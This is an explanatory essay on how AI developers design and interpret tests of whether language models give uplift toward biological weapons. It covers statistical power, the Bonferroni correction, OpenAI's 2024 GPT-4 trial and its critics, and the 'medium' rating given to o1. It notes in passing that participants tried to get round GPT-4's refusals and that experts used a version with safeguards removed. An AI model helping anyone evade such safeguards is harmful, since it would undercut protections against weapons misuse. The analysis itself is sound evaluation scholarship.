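# How AI developers interpret their own tests of biological-weapons uplift when they want to release a model

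## What these tests measure and what a company stands to lose from the result

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text, including a good deal of biology. This knowledge is useful to students, doctors and researchers, but it might also help somebody trying to make a biological weapon, so the leading AI developers test new models for this danger. Each developer works under a policy it wrote itself. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its policy the Preparedness Framework. By July 2025, every safety framework from a leading developer mentioned biological risk, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025).

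These policies set capability thresholds at which the developer must add stronger safeguards or keep the model off the market. Safeguards include training the model to refuse risky requests, using classifiers (small AI systems that spot and block such requests), limiting who gets access, and securing the model's weights (the file of numbers needed to run a copy). The developer describes its tests in a system card, a report released with the model.

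Government institutes in the United States and Britain do some of the testing, but for the most part the company that built the model also picks the tests, interprets the results and decides whether to release it. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomed Anthropic's newer risk reports but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. A series of fairly technical choices determines whether companies in this position understate the risk, overstate it or get it about right.

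### Uplift and the tests for it

A model that can recite a dangerous fact adds little if the same fact is one search away. Developers therefore care about uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with a model than with existing resources such as the internet. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to measure it as a ratio:

U = (performance with the model) / (performance without it)

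If people with only the internet score 20 out of 100 and people with a model score 50, U is 2.5. A value of 1 means the model made no difference. If people without the model cannot do the task at all, the denominator is zero and U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for a new capability. The ratio is easy to read but depends heavily on the starting point. A rise from 2% to 10% success is a fivefold uplift, while a rise from 40% to 80% is only twofold, even though far more people succeed in the second case.

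Most of the tests that developers report are question sets that a computer can grade, and they do not measure uplift. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the tests of eight developers and found that question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Question sets are inexpensive to run and allow comparison between models and over time. One of the hardest is the Virology Capabilities Test from the organisation SecureBio, which asks about practical problems in laboratory work. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. By June 2025, OpenAI's model o3 had reached 43.8%. It is hard to say what such a score means for a beginner in a real laboratory, because the model answered alone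 and nobody had to use its answers.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to draw dangerous help out of a model and judge what they get. They can find problems that no question writer thought of. But Vaccaro and colleagues point out that the exercise usually ends once harmful content appears, and that reports rarely compare the results with what a motivated person could find using ordinary tools. Without that comparison, the exercise can't measure how much uplift the model provides.

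An uplift trial compares a group given the model with a control group given only the internet. Most trials by developers have involved only written work. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the internet alone and some with a version of Claude that had its safeguards removed, and biodefence experts then graded the plans. This comes much closer to measuring how much a model would help someone acquire a weapon, but it leaves out the hands-on skill, materials and persistence that a real attempt would take. A plan that graders rate highly could still fail in the laboratory.

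Laboratory trials test some of that directly, using harmless stand-in tasks. Anthropic ran a small one in 2024 with eight people and basic procedures. It found no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet, and Anthropic concluded that the pilot was not strong evidence either way. Larger trials followed. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which had access to models from OpenAI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an eight-week trial that randomly assigned novices to work with or without the models on five laboratory tasks, over 39 four-hour sessions. Its funders, which included an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, advised on the design but had no authority over it.

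Even a trial like that can mislead. Ho and Berg note that it may overstate uplift if the stand-in task is too simple or the organisers supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to get, and may understate it if participants have less time and determination than an attacker. Such a trial also takes months, and by the time it ends the developer has usually released a stronger model.

### Ruling a model out

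No ethical test can reproduce the real threat, so developers have often made a "rule-out" argument that a model that fails a test easier than making a weapon cannot be of much help in making one. This inference is sound if the test is clearly easier than the real task and the model clearly fails it.

Both conditions are necessary. If a test is harder in some respects than anything an attacker would need to do, a model that fails it may still be dangerous. If the test is suitably easy but the model scores about as well as experts, the developer loses its reason for calling the model safe, though it has not shown that the model is dangerous. Ho and Berg make much the same point about question sets, where a poor score is reassuring but a good one is highly ambiguous.

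Cheap tests served developers well until models passed the expert baselines. After that, a developer had to find harder tests, run expensive trials, or concede that it could no longer rule out the danger. Anthropic made that concession in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4.

### From a score to a decision

Getting from a test to a release decision takes several judgements, and the first is which test to use. If a developer relies on rule-out, a test that is harder than it needs to be will make its model look safer.

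The meaning of a model's score also depends on the human baseline. A score of 60% is alarming if experts get 40% but comforting if they get 90%. The baseline in turn depends on who the experts were, how long they had, and whether they could use the internet or specialist software.

Elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, also affects the result. Active safeguards, poor prompts, missing tools and inexperienced users all lower scores. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices weren't getting the models' best performance. A trial with novices measures what they achieve now, and a determined person with more practice might achieve more.

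Developers must also choose a cut-off, the score at which a test counts as a warning, and they rarely publish their reasons for choosing it. In the paper trial for Claude Opus 4, the internet group scored 25%, and Anthropic set the mark for significant additional risk at five times that. Ho and Berg asked whether this meant a score of 125%, and the system card did not give the range of possible scores. Anthropic had at least published a cut-off, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had set out no clear ones for their individual tests.

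The last judgement is how to interpret the wording of the companies' own commitments. Vaccaro and colleagues quote OpenAI's promise to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" and Anthropic's promise to identify models that "significantly help" people to deploy such weapons. The company decides how much help is meaningful. The word "significant" is also ambiguous, because in statistics it has a technical meaning that has little to do with importance.

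### What "not significant" means

In a hypothetical trial with 25 people in each group, 5 succeed in the internet group (20%) and 10 succeed in the group with the model (40%). The doubled success rate could mean that the model helped, or that the second group happened to contain more capable people.

A significance test calculates how often luck would produce a gap at least this large if the model made no difference. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when that figure is below 5%. Here it is about 12%, so a report could correctly state that the trial found no significant difference. That means only that the data do not rule out luck, not that the model made no difference. The best single estimate in this example is still that the model doubled people's chances.

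A confidence interval is a less misleading way to present the same situation. It gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. Researchers construct a 95% interval so that, over many repetitions of a study, 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. In the imaginary trial, the interval for U runs from about 0.8 to about 5, so the model might slightly reduce success or might multiply it by five.

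A trial with 25 people per group can easily miss a real effect. If a model raises success from 20% to 40%, a trial of that size will reach significance only about one time in three. Raising that chance, called statistical power, to 95% would take roughly 135 people per group. Most published trials grade work on a scale, which gives more information per participant than counting successes, but small groups still limit their power. Vaccaro and colleagues tabulated eight published trials on biological, chemical and related weapons tasks. Four did not state how many people took part, and none of the others had more than 25 participants or teams in a group.

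Even a clearly significant result can leave a lot of room for interpretation. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks as novices with the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The whole interval lies above 1, so luck is a poor explanation. But if a developer had set its cut-off at fivefold, it could truthfully report that the estimate fell short, and a critic could correctly reply that the real figure may well be above the cut-off.

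Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety trials should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, which guards mainly against false positives (finding an effect that isn't there). In a safety trial, a false negative may be worse because it makes a dangerous model look harmless. They recommend 95% power to detect the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, and leniency in correcting for testing many outcomes at once (with the Bonferroni correction, for example), since strict corrections can hide real effects. They also recommend that a developer that wants to claim safety run an equivalence test, in which it names in advance the range of effects too small to matter and makes its claim only if the data place the true effect inside that range. The imaginary trial would fail any sensible equivalence test. Someone must still decide how much uplift is too much, however. Vaccaro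 and colleagues use a fivefold uplift as their example of a worrying effect, but a trial that only just meets their standard for detecting it could easily miss a twofold one.

The argument for giving priority to avoiding false negatives compares expected losses. M is the loss from a missed danger, F is the loss from a false alarm, and p is the probability that the model is dangerous. Extra safeguards are worth having when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F. If a miss would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, they are worth having once the probability of danger exceeds 1%. A conventional significance test instead starts from the assumption that the model makes no difference, and keeps it until the data show otherwise.

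This does not mean that caution is always the right choice, because nobody knows M precisely and false alarms also harm people, including researchers and patients whose harmless questions go unanswered. It also matters whether the developer can fix a problem after release, since it can add a classifier to a model that runs on its own computers but cannot recall weights it has published for download.

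### What a high rating costs

Anthropic's releases in 2026 give some idea of the commercial side of F. In June it launched Claude Fable 5, at the time the most capable model it had made generally available. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said that the company had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly", and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. When they did, a weaker model answered instead. But at launch nearly all biology queries went to the weaker model, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), and users complained that harmless requests were blocked and sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

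Two months later the company loosened the rules, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's own testing. In September, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) listed safeguards, along with price and data retention, as subjects of customer feedback. The version with safeguards suited to life-science work was available only through the company's trusted access programmes. A high rating therefore means engineering work, annoyed customers and a smaller market for the full product. It can also delay release, and a rival's model may go on sale first.

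Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its November 2026 share offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). But its position between releases was less secure than that figure suggests. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) put its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. Mowshowitz thought this growth was slow by Anthropic's standards and attributed it partly to Anthropic's own disappointing models and a strong one from OpenAI. If that is right, a single period of weak releases affects revenue almost immediately.

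Safety policies also refer to competition. In the 2026 version of its RSP, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the world could end up less safe. Mowshowitz quotes and criticises this passage in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The argument may be correct, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to release a model.

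Developers also have incentives to disclose danger. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares, describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk as it prepares* (2026), the filing also warned investors that the company's best models had shown capabilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people seeking chemical or biological weapons. A company that hid a known danger would risk lawsuits. Some critics argue that developers even profit from making their products sound dangerous.

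Incentives alone do not show that any rating was biased. Small trials tend to miss real effects regardless of what the people running them hope to find, so a procedure can make a "safe" result more likely without anyone intending it.

It would be better evidence of bias if a developer changed a cut-off or a method of analysis after the results came in, in the direction that allowed release. Preregistration, where researchers file their plan before they see the data, makes such changes visible. It would also be evidence of bias if outside testers with the same model and comparable effort kept finding more capability than the developer had, or if a developer dropped or postponed the tests most likely to count against release. Evidence against bias includes decisions that went against the company's interests when the test results were unclear, such as the stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4,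 which Ho and Berg considered largely justified. No single case is conclusive. Honest mistakes should sometimes favour release and sometimes count against it, so a long run of mistakes that all favoured release would be difficult to put down to chance.

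## OpenAI's 2024 GPT-4 study and the finding of "mild" uplift

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, published on 31 January 2024, described what was then the largest uplift trial on biological threats. It reported that GPT-4, at the time the company's strongest model, gave people "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy on written tasks about making such threats. GPT-4 had been on sale since the previous March, so no release depended on the result. OpenAI wanted to develop a "tripwire" for its new Preparedness Framework, a test that would show when a later model required caution. The dispute that followed was mostly about one statistical correction and a footnote in which OpenAI described what the result would have been without it.

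### The experiment

OpenAI ran the study with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm. They recruited 50 experts, who had doctorates in biology and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students, who had taken at least one university course in biology. In each cohort, 25 people chosen at random could use only the internet, and the other 25 could also use GPT-4.

In the GPT-4 group, experts used a research version of the model that answered dangerous questions directly, while students used the standard version, which often refused. OpenAI restricted the research version to vetted experts for security reasons.

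OpenAI divided the making of a biological threat into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release), and every participant did one written task for each. Each task concerned a different agent and process, so that no participant would learn a complete route to any weapon. Participants worked alone in supervised sessions of up to five hours and typically finished in about three. Those with GPT-4 could use it as much or as little as they liked.

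OpenAI measured the accuracy, completeness and innovation of each answer, the time participants took, and how difficult they found each task. Accuracy meant how many of the key steps an answer contained, completeness meant how much of the detail needed to carry out those steps it contained, and innovation meant new approaches to the task. An expert from Gryphon scored these three from 1 to 10 against a prepared rubric, a second expert confirmed the scores, and OpenAI ran an automated check. The human graders did not know which answers came from participants with GPT-4.

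Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 points higher on completeness than experts with only the internet. Students gained less, 0.25 points on accuracy and 0.41 on completeness. GPT-4 brought students up to the level of experts with only the internet on two tasks, magnification and formulation. Innovation scores were low in every group, and OpenAI saw no clear difference in time or difficulty. It reported that none of the differences was statistically significant.

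Vaccaro and colleagues calculated an uplift ratio of 1.15 for the study, so people scored about 15% higher with the model. This ratio slightly understates the improvement because the scoring scale starts at 1 rather than 0.

### Fifty comparisons and a footnote

If a researcher runs one significance test at the usual 5% level and there is no real effect, the chance of a false alarm is 5%. The chance of at least one false alarm grows quickly with more tests. For 50 independent tests it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, so a researcher who ran all 50 and reported only the most striking result would nearly always be reporting a false alarm.

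The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. For 50 tests, each result must reach 0.05 / 50 = 0.001, meaning luck would produce it less than once in a thousand tries. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm to 5% or less, but it makes real effects much harder to detect. The correction is also stricter than necessary when the tests are related, as they were here, because the same people did all five tasks and accurate answers tend to be complete too.

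OpenAI compared the groups on all five measures, for each of the five tasks and both cohorts, which made 50 tests. None was significant after the correction.

OpenAI qualified this in footnote C, writing that the difference would have been statistically significant if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so had not adjusted for multiple comparisons. The footnote gives no p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if the model made no difference). It is also unclear whether "this difference" means the experts' gain, the students' or both together.

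Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average with or without the correction, which affected only whether OpenAI could call the difference statistically significant. Total accuracy was the subject of OpenAI's headline finding, and it comes closer to answering the study's question than any of the 50 separate comparisons.

OpenAI had some reason to correct for multiple comparisons. It listed five measures and two cohorts, and the write-up mentions no preregistered plan that made total accuracy the main outcome. A researcher who looks at many results and then says that only one mattered gains an unfair advantage, even if the choice is sensible, so the p-value behind footnote C should be discounted somewhat. A reasonable compromise would have been to correct for two tests of accuracy, one per cohort, with a cut-off of 0.025 for each. Correcting for 50 tests is appropriate for identifying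 which tasks and measures GPT-4 affected, but it is a poor way to find out whether GPT-4 helped at all.

### What groups of 25 could detect

The size of the groups mattered as much as the correction. Researchers usually express the sensitivity of a trial in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. For two groups of n people each, the smallest effect that a trial will reliably detect is approximately

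d = (z₁ + z₂) × √(2/n)

Here z₁ depends on the cut-off for significance, and z₂ depends on the power the researcher wants. OpenAI used a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement. For such a test at the 0.05 level, z₁ is 1.645, and for 80% power, z₂ is 0.842. With 25 people in each group, √(2/25) is 0.283, so d is 2.487 × 0.283, or about 0.7 standard deviations. At the corrected level of 0.001, z₁ rises to 3.09 and d to about 1.1.

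The table shows the same calculation for corrections of different strictness. It also shows the chance, under each correction, of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, which is medium-sized by convention.

| Tests corrected for | Cut-off for each test | Effect detected with 80% power | Chance of detecting half a standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (total accuracy) | 0.05 | 0.70 | 55% |
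| 2 (total accuracy, each cohort) | 0.025 | 0.79 | 42% |
| 10 (accuracy, each task and cohort) | 0.005 | 0.97 | 21% |
| 50 (everything) | 0.001 | 1.11 | 9% |

To produce an effect of 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large, GPT-4 would have had to lift the average participant who used it above roughly 87% of the people who had only the internet. The corrected test would have missed a medium-sized effect on any one comparison about 91% of the time.

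Testing tasks separately also makes a gain harder to detect, because a score on one task is noisier than a person's average over five. Suppose, using invented figures, that scores on a single task have a standard deviation of 2.5 points and that a person's scores on any two tasks correlate at 0.3. A gain of 0.88 points is then about 0.35 standard deviations on one task, and the corrected test would detect it about 3% of the time. Averaging each person's five scores reduces the standard deviation to about 1.7 points. The same gain is now 0.53 standard deviations, and a single uncorrected test would detect it about 60% of the time. It is therefore unsurprising that the result for total accuracy was significant when none of the 50 comparisons were.

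OpenAI acknowledged that the trial could detect "only very large effect sizes", because cost, time and the wish to expose few people to dangerous information had limited it to 100 participants. This is hard to reconcile with the headline claim of "at most a mild uplift", which puts an upper limit on the effect. A study that could miss fairly large effects can't support such a limit merely by finding no statistically significant effect.

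A confidence interval would have been a better guide, and footnote C gives enough information for a rough estimate of one. If the footnote refers to the experts' 0.88-point gain, and that gain only just reached significance in a one-sided test, the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.9 points. If the result was more clearly significant, the interval is narrower. The experts' true gain could therefore have been anything from nothing to nearly two points on a ten-point scale. Whether a two-point gain would still be "mild" is a judgement about biology and security that OpenAI said it did not know how to make.

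### Marcus's critique

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, argued in his newsletter that OpenAI had misanalysed its data and so underreported the risk, though he guessed that the error was accidental. Some of his arguments are better than others.

His main objection was to the Bonferroni correction. He wrote that it suits "fishing expeditions", in which a scientist makes many comparisons without a clear hypothesis. OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis, that access to a language model makes people more accurate, and needed only one test of it. This argument is largely right, subject to the caveat about preregistration. But he went too far in quoting a friend's opinion that a more sophisticated analysis would "almost certainly" show a "massively significant" effect, because Footnote C supports only "significant".

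Marcus also pointed out that failing to find a significant difference does not prove that there is none, and that 25 people per group is very few. The power calculation supports him, and OpenAI had said much the same about its sample. He was right, too, that GPT-4's results could not show that its successors would be safe. OpenAI had not claimed that they could, and it warned that future systems might give "sizable benefits to malicious actors".

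Marcus also criticized OpenAI's analysis of high scores. As well as comparing averages, OpenAI had counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy on each task, which it treated as a level of increased concern. Marcus called the cut-off arbitrary and said, correctly, that cut-offs discard information. Even in the best case, where scores follow a bell curve and the cut-off is in the middle, replacing each score with a pass or a fail loses about as much precision as discarding a third of the participants. A cut-off near the top of the scale loses more. But OpenAI had a sensible reason to look at high scores. An average can rise because weak answers become mediocre, which is much less worrying than good answers becoming nearly perfect. OpenAI also tried other cut-offs. It found that 7 gave similar results, and that on most tasks too few people scored 9 or 10 for a useful analysis.

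Marcus then used those counts to argue that the effect was real. In all five tasks, more experts reached 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it. If the model made no difference, he reasoned, each task would be like a coin toss, and the chance of five tosses all coming up heads is 1 in 32, or about 3%. "Even by that crude measure, the result is significant," he wrote.

This reasoning assumes that the five tasks were independent, but the same 50 experts did all of them. If chance had put a few more of the able experts in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to come out ahead on every task. If anyone good at one task were equally good at the others, the chance of the GPT-4 group leading on all five by luck would be 1 in 2. If a person's scores on any two tasks correlate at 0.3, the chance is roughly 1 in 10, and at 0.5 it is about 1 in 6. The same objection applies, though less strongly, to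 Marcus's friend's observation that nine of ten comparisons of accuracy favoured GPT-4, because five of those comparisons came from one set of people and five from another.

OpenAI had also run a test that avoids this difficulty. It added up the tasks on which each participant reached the cut-off and compared the totals, so each person counted once. OpenAI reported that the experts' increase was not significant by this test either, but that the effect size was "moderately large". Results like this are borderline with groups of 25, because an effect of half a standard deviation would give a p-value of about 0.04 in a one-sided test and 0.08 in a two-sided one.

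The most eye-catching number in the critique was a fourfold increase. On the formulation task, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the cut-off, against 1 of the 25 without it. Marcus found it "shocking" that neither OpenAI nor the press had mentioned this. But with counts so small, luck is a perfectly good explanation. If five of the 50 experts were going to reach the cut-off anyway, and OpenAI had divided the 50 at random, the chance that four or more of the five would land in the GPT-4 group is

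[C(25,4) × C(25,1) + C(25,5)] / C(50,5) = 369,380 / 2,118,760 ≈ 0.17

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. A split at least this lopsided would turn up about one time in six with a useless model. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from roughly 0.5 to 33, and if a single success had fallen in the other group the ratio would have been 1.5 instead of 4. OpenAI used a slightly more sensitive method, Barnard's exact test, and also found nothing significant. Marcus had, besides, picked out one task from ten combinations of task and cohort after seeing the results, which is just the practice that the Bonferroni correction guards against.

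The fourfold figure is still worth some attention, because a rare success matters more here than the average result. Marcus was right that one malicious expert who succeeds could cause a catastrophe, and that would have been a good reason to test more people on that task. He recommended a follow-up with more experts and a single preregistered test, which would have settled most of the argument.

Finally, he complained that OpenAI had reported neither its p-value nor its statistical test. This is only partly fair. The appendix names the tests and gives p-values for the high scores, but omits the most important one, for total accuracy.

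Matthew Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, took a more moderate view. He noted that the same difference in scores could have been significant with many more participants, and that a perceived conflict of interest will remain whenever AI companies fund studies of their own models. But he wrote that "the results" would have been significant without the correction, while OpenAI conceded this only for total accuracy, in footnote C.

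### Choices that moved the result

Several features of the design probably made GPT-4 look less helpful than it could have been. The most serious was that the students used a version that refused some requests. By one count, OpenAI found refusals or technical errors in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts', though by another the gap was smaller (28 responses against 17). It also noticed that students spent a good deal of time trying to get round the safeguards. For security reasons, neither version of GPT-4 had tools such as web browsing or data analysis, which OpenAI thought could have made it noticeably more useful.

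Participants also didn't have to use the model, and some who had GPT-4 never did. The study still counted them in the GPT-4 group, which pulled that group's average towards the internet group's. OpenAI argued that this was realistic, because an attacker might also fail to see how a model could help. That argument is reasonable for an estimate of average risk, but less so for a tripwire, which should respond to what a determined user could achieve.

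The cut-off of 8 out of 10 made it harder for a gain to register, as explained above. The effect of the scoring rule is less clear. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so, as Walsh noted, someone who made one early mistake could score about the same as someone who had found nothing. This would hide any help GPT-4 gave with later steps but exaggerate help with the first ones. The five-hour limit probably made little difference, because although real attackers have far longer, only two of the 100 participants ran out of time.

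Other choices made the study more likely to find uplift. Experts used a version of GPT-4 that was unavailable to the public, so their gain may overstate what the public version would have given them, though theirs is the right version to test if the worry is that someone will steal the model or defeat its safeguards. Participants had training in getting good answers from a language model. OpenAI used one-sided statistical tests, which make an improvement easier to detect. The gains in completeness may partly reflect writing habits, because GPT-4 tends to produce long, detailed answers, while a person searching the web doesn't write down everything they find. Long answers in a recognisable style could also have given graders a clue about who had used the model.

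The study also measured only access to information. OpenAI found that people could already find a surprising amount of dangerous material with a quick search, and it concluded that a lack of equipment or practical expertise was more likely to hold attackers back.

One of the most important of these choices affected the two cohorts differently, so their effects do not simply cancel out. Only the experts had the version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while refusals held back the students. The experts gained 0.88 points and the students 0.25, but the difference may come from the people or from the version of the model they had, and the study's design cannot separate the two. The results therefore do not show that language models help experts more than beginners. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions about students, partly because its student volunteers were older and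 better educated than it had intended.

The trial never tested how much an unrestricted GPT-4 could help the students, who were its closest thing to novices. This gap matters because later safety policies, including OpenAI's, are largely concerned with novices. The students' gain of 0.25 points with the restricted model is weak evidence that an unrestricted one would have helped them little.

### OpenAI's wording and everyone else's

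The strict correction, the small groups and the students' restricted model together made a reassuring result more likely than it should have been. That does not mean OpenAI was trying to get one. It disclosed the fact that its critics used against it, in footnote C, and it released the data, making this the only trial with public data among those that Vaccaro and colleagues tabulated.

OpenAI also warned against relying on statistical significance. It wrote that many modern methods aim to minimise false positives, whereas in tests of model risk false negatives are "potentially much more costly". Vaccaro and colleagues made the same argument two years later. Yet OpenAI put the correction in the main text and total accuracy in the footnote, when its own argument seems to favour the opposite arrangement. Without a preregistered plan, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI chose the correction before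 or after seeing the results.

The discussion section was more candid than the headline. In it, OpenAI interpreted the results as showing that the research version of GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats". It listed this as one difference from a recent study by the research organisation RAND, which had found no significant effect. OpenAI also admitted that it was uncertain what the increases meant. It had not yet decided how much extra access to information would be dangerous, and said this needed more work.

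Shorter accounts of the study, including OpenAI's own, left out most of this uncertainty. In the post announcing the study, reproduced by Silicon Republic, OpenAI described current models as "at most, mildly useful for this kind of misuse", although it had tested only one. It also left out the statement that the uplift was "not large enough to be conclusive".

Most press coverage made the finding sound even more reassuring. Bloomberg's *OpenAI says GPT-4 poses little risk of helping create bioweapons* turned a finding about scores on written tasks into a statement about risk, though its opening line kept the words "at most". Quartz reported that GPT-4 "doesn't pose a risk" of helping people create biological threats, but quoted OpenAI's more careful interpretation a few paragraphs later. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, an item in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, described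 the model as "no more risky than online search" and welcomed the result as a counter to alarmism. It is the clearest example of reading "not significant" as "no difference", even though it also reported the score increases that contradict that reading.

Sceptical coverage had its own mistakes. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Probably Won’t Make a Bioweapon* suggested that OpenAI wanted to ease policymakers' concerns, and Anders (2024) repeated this to readers of the news site Semafor in *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*. Gizmodo's only evidence about OpenAI's motives was the timing, three months after a White House order on AI that mentioned the danger of biological weapons. Gizmodo also reported the experts' 0.88-point gain as "an 8.8% increase", which would be correct only if experts without GPT-4 had scored 10 out of 10. If they had averaged 5, the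 increase would be nearly 18%.

The Verge's article, *OpenAI says there's only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons*, did quote the footnote, and concluded that the findings seemed to understate GPT-4's advantage. But it also suggested that the uplift was mild only because of how OpenAI had adjusted the data, although the adjustment did not change the size of the uplift. Both The Verge and Gizmodo also told readers that all participants with GPT-4 had the unrestricted version. Readers who believed this would take the students' gain of 0.25 points as the most that an unrestricted model could help students.

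Later papers summarize the result in a few words in tables of previous work, and small differences in wording affect whether readers can tell that it is disputed. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) records "no statistically significant uplift". *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the uplift as at most mild and not significant "after correction".

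## OpenAI's "medium" rating for o1 and the models that followed

OpenAI had wanted its GPT-4 study to help it build a tripwire for biological risk. Within eight months, on 12 September 2024, it released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, both trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. It rated both "medium" for biological weapons, up from "low" for GPT-4o, its previous main model. The next level, "high", would have delayed their release until OpenAI added stronger safeguards.

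### What medium and high meant

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set four levels of risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model was rated low if it was about as useful as textbooks and search engines, and medium if it gave experts "meaningfully improved assistance" in making a known weapon. It was rated high if it would enable "anyone with basic training in a relevant field" to make one. OpenAI's example of such training was an introductory undergraduate biology course. A model was also rated high if it would enable an expert to develop a new kind of threat. The top level, critical, included models that would enable anyone at all to make a known weapon.

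OpenAI thought that helping experts carried limited risk, because they already have the expertise and a reputation to protect. Giving the same ability to people with basic training would be "a major increase in accessibility".

OpenAI could release only models that rated medium or below after safeguards. If a model rated high without safeguards, OpenAI would have to reduce the risk to medium before release, perhaps by limiting access to trusted users, and protect the model better against theft. A model that rated medium without safeguards needed neither step. So the most consequential question about o1 was whether it could help somebody who had taken one biology course make a biological weapon.

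OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that reviews the test results, gave o1-preview the same rating before and after safeguards, "to err on the side of caution". This was strict, since it gave OpenAI no credit for training the model to refuse. It also meant that OpenAI could not have released o1-preview if the panel had rated it high before safeguards.

The panel only gave advice. OpenAI's leadership appointed its members and made the final decision, which the board could reverse. OpenAI said that pausing a release might be necessary as a "last resort". It also called its definitions of the levels speculative.

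### The grounds for medium

The evidence that o1-preview could help experts was fairly strong. The *o1 System Card* reports that 44 biologists compared answers from OpenAI's models with some of the best answers human experts had written with internet access. They preferred o1-preview's answer for accuracy 72% of the time, and 74% of the time they thought its procedure would be easier to carry out in a laboratory. GPT-4o only about matched the experts on accuracy. Six experts also spent a week answering questions using a version of o1-preview without the usual safety training. All six said it helped significantly beyond what the internet offered, although OpenAI described no control group.

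OpenAI gave its reason for rating the models no higher than medium in a single sentence. It wrote that the models did not enable non-experts to make biological threats because doing so "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace".

Whatever the models scored, this reason does not fit the definition of high, which a model meets if it gives enough *assistance* for a person with basic training to succeed. A model could do that by coaching someone through laboratory work and explaining what went wrong, without replacing any skill. If a high rating required a chatbot to replace hands-on laboratory skills, no chatbot would get one, and there would be little point in testing them.

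The best evidence on this question would have come from novices. OpenAI's framework illustrated a low rating with an uplift trial on undergraduates, much like the student half of its GPT-4 study, but the biological tests OpenAI listed for o1-preview included no trial with novices. OpenAI was developing a laboratory study with Los Alamos National Laboratory that would have addressed the question much more directly, but it released the model before that study was finished. In the meantime, it used sets of multiple-choice questions as an early indicator.

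### Righetti's analysis of the three tests

A month after the release, Luca Righetti published a critique of these tests in a personal capacity. He worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which had funded two of the three. A test can rule out that a model is able to help a novice in the laboratory only if the test is clearly easier than giving that help and the model clearly fails it. Righetti concluded that none of the three tests met both conditions for o1-preview.

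| Test | o1-preview | Human experts | Clearly easier than helping a novice? | Clearly failed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtocolQA | 81% (final model) | about 79%, with Google | Probably | No |
| Tacit knowledge | 69.1% (near-final) | none published at the time | Possibly | Unknown |
| Cloning Scenarios | 39.4% (near-final) | 60%, with specialist software | No | Below experts, but perhaps with room to improve |

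In ProtocolQA, the model has to find errors that the question writers have introduced into ordinary laboratory protocols. Righetti thought the test was fairly easy compared with real laboratory work, especially as the questions were multiple choice, so a clear failure would have been reassuring. Instead, the final version of o1-preview scored 81%. The test's creators had found that experts with Google scored about 79%, a figure that OpenAI left out of its card. Because the test has only 108 questions, the 95% interval for the model's score runs from roughly 73% to 87%, so the sensible reading is that it did about as well as the experts. This result doesn't rule out that the model could coach a novice, but it doesn't show that it could, because picking the right option from a list is much easier than diagnosing a failed experiment from a confused description of it.

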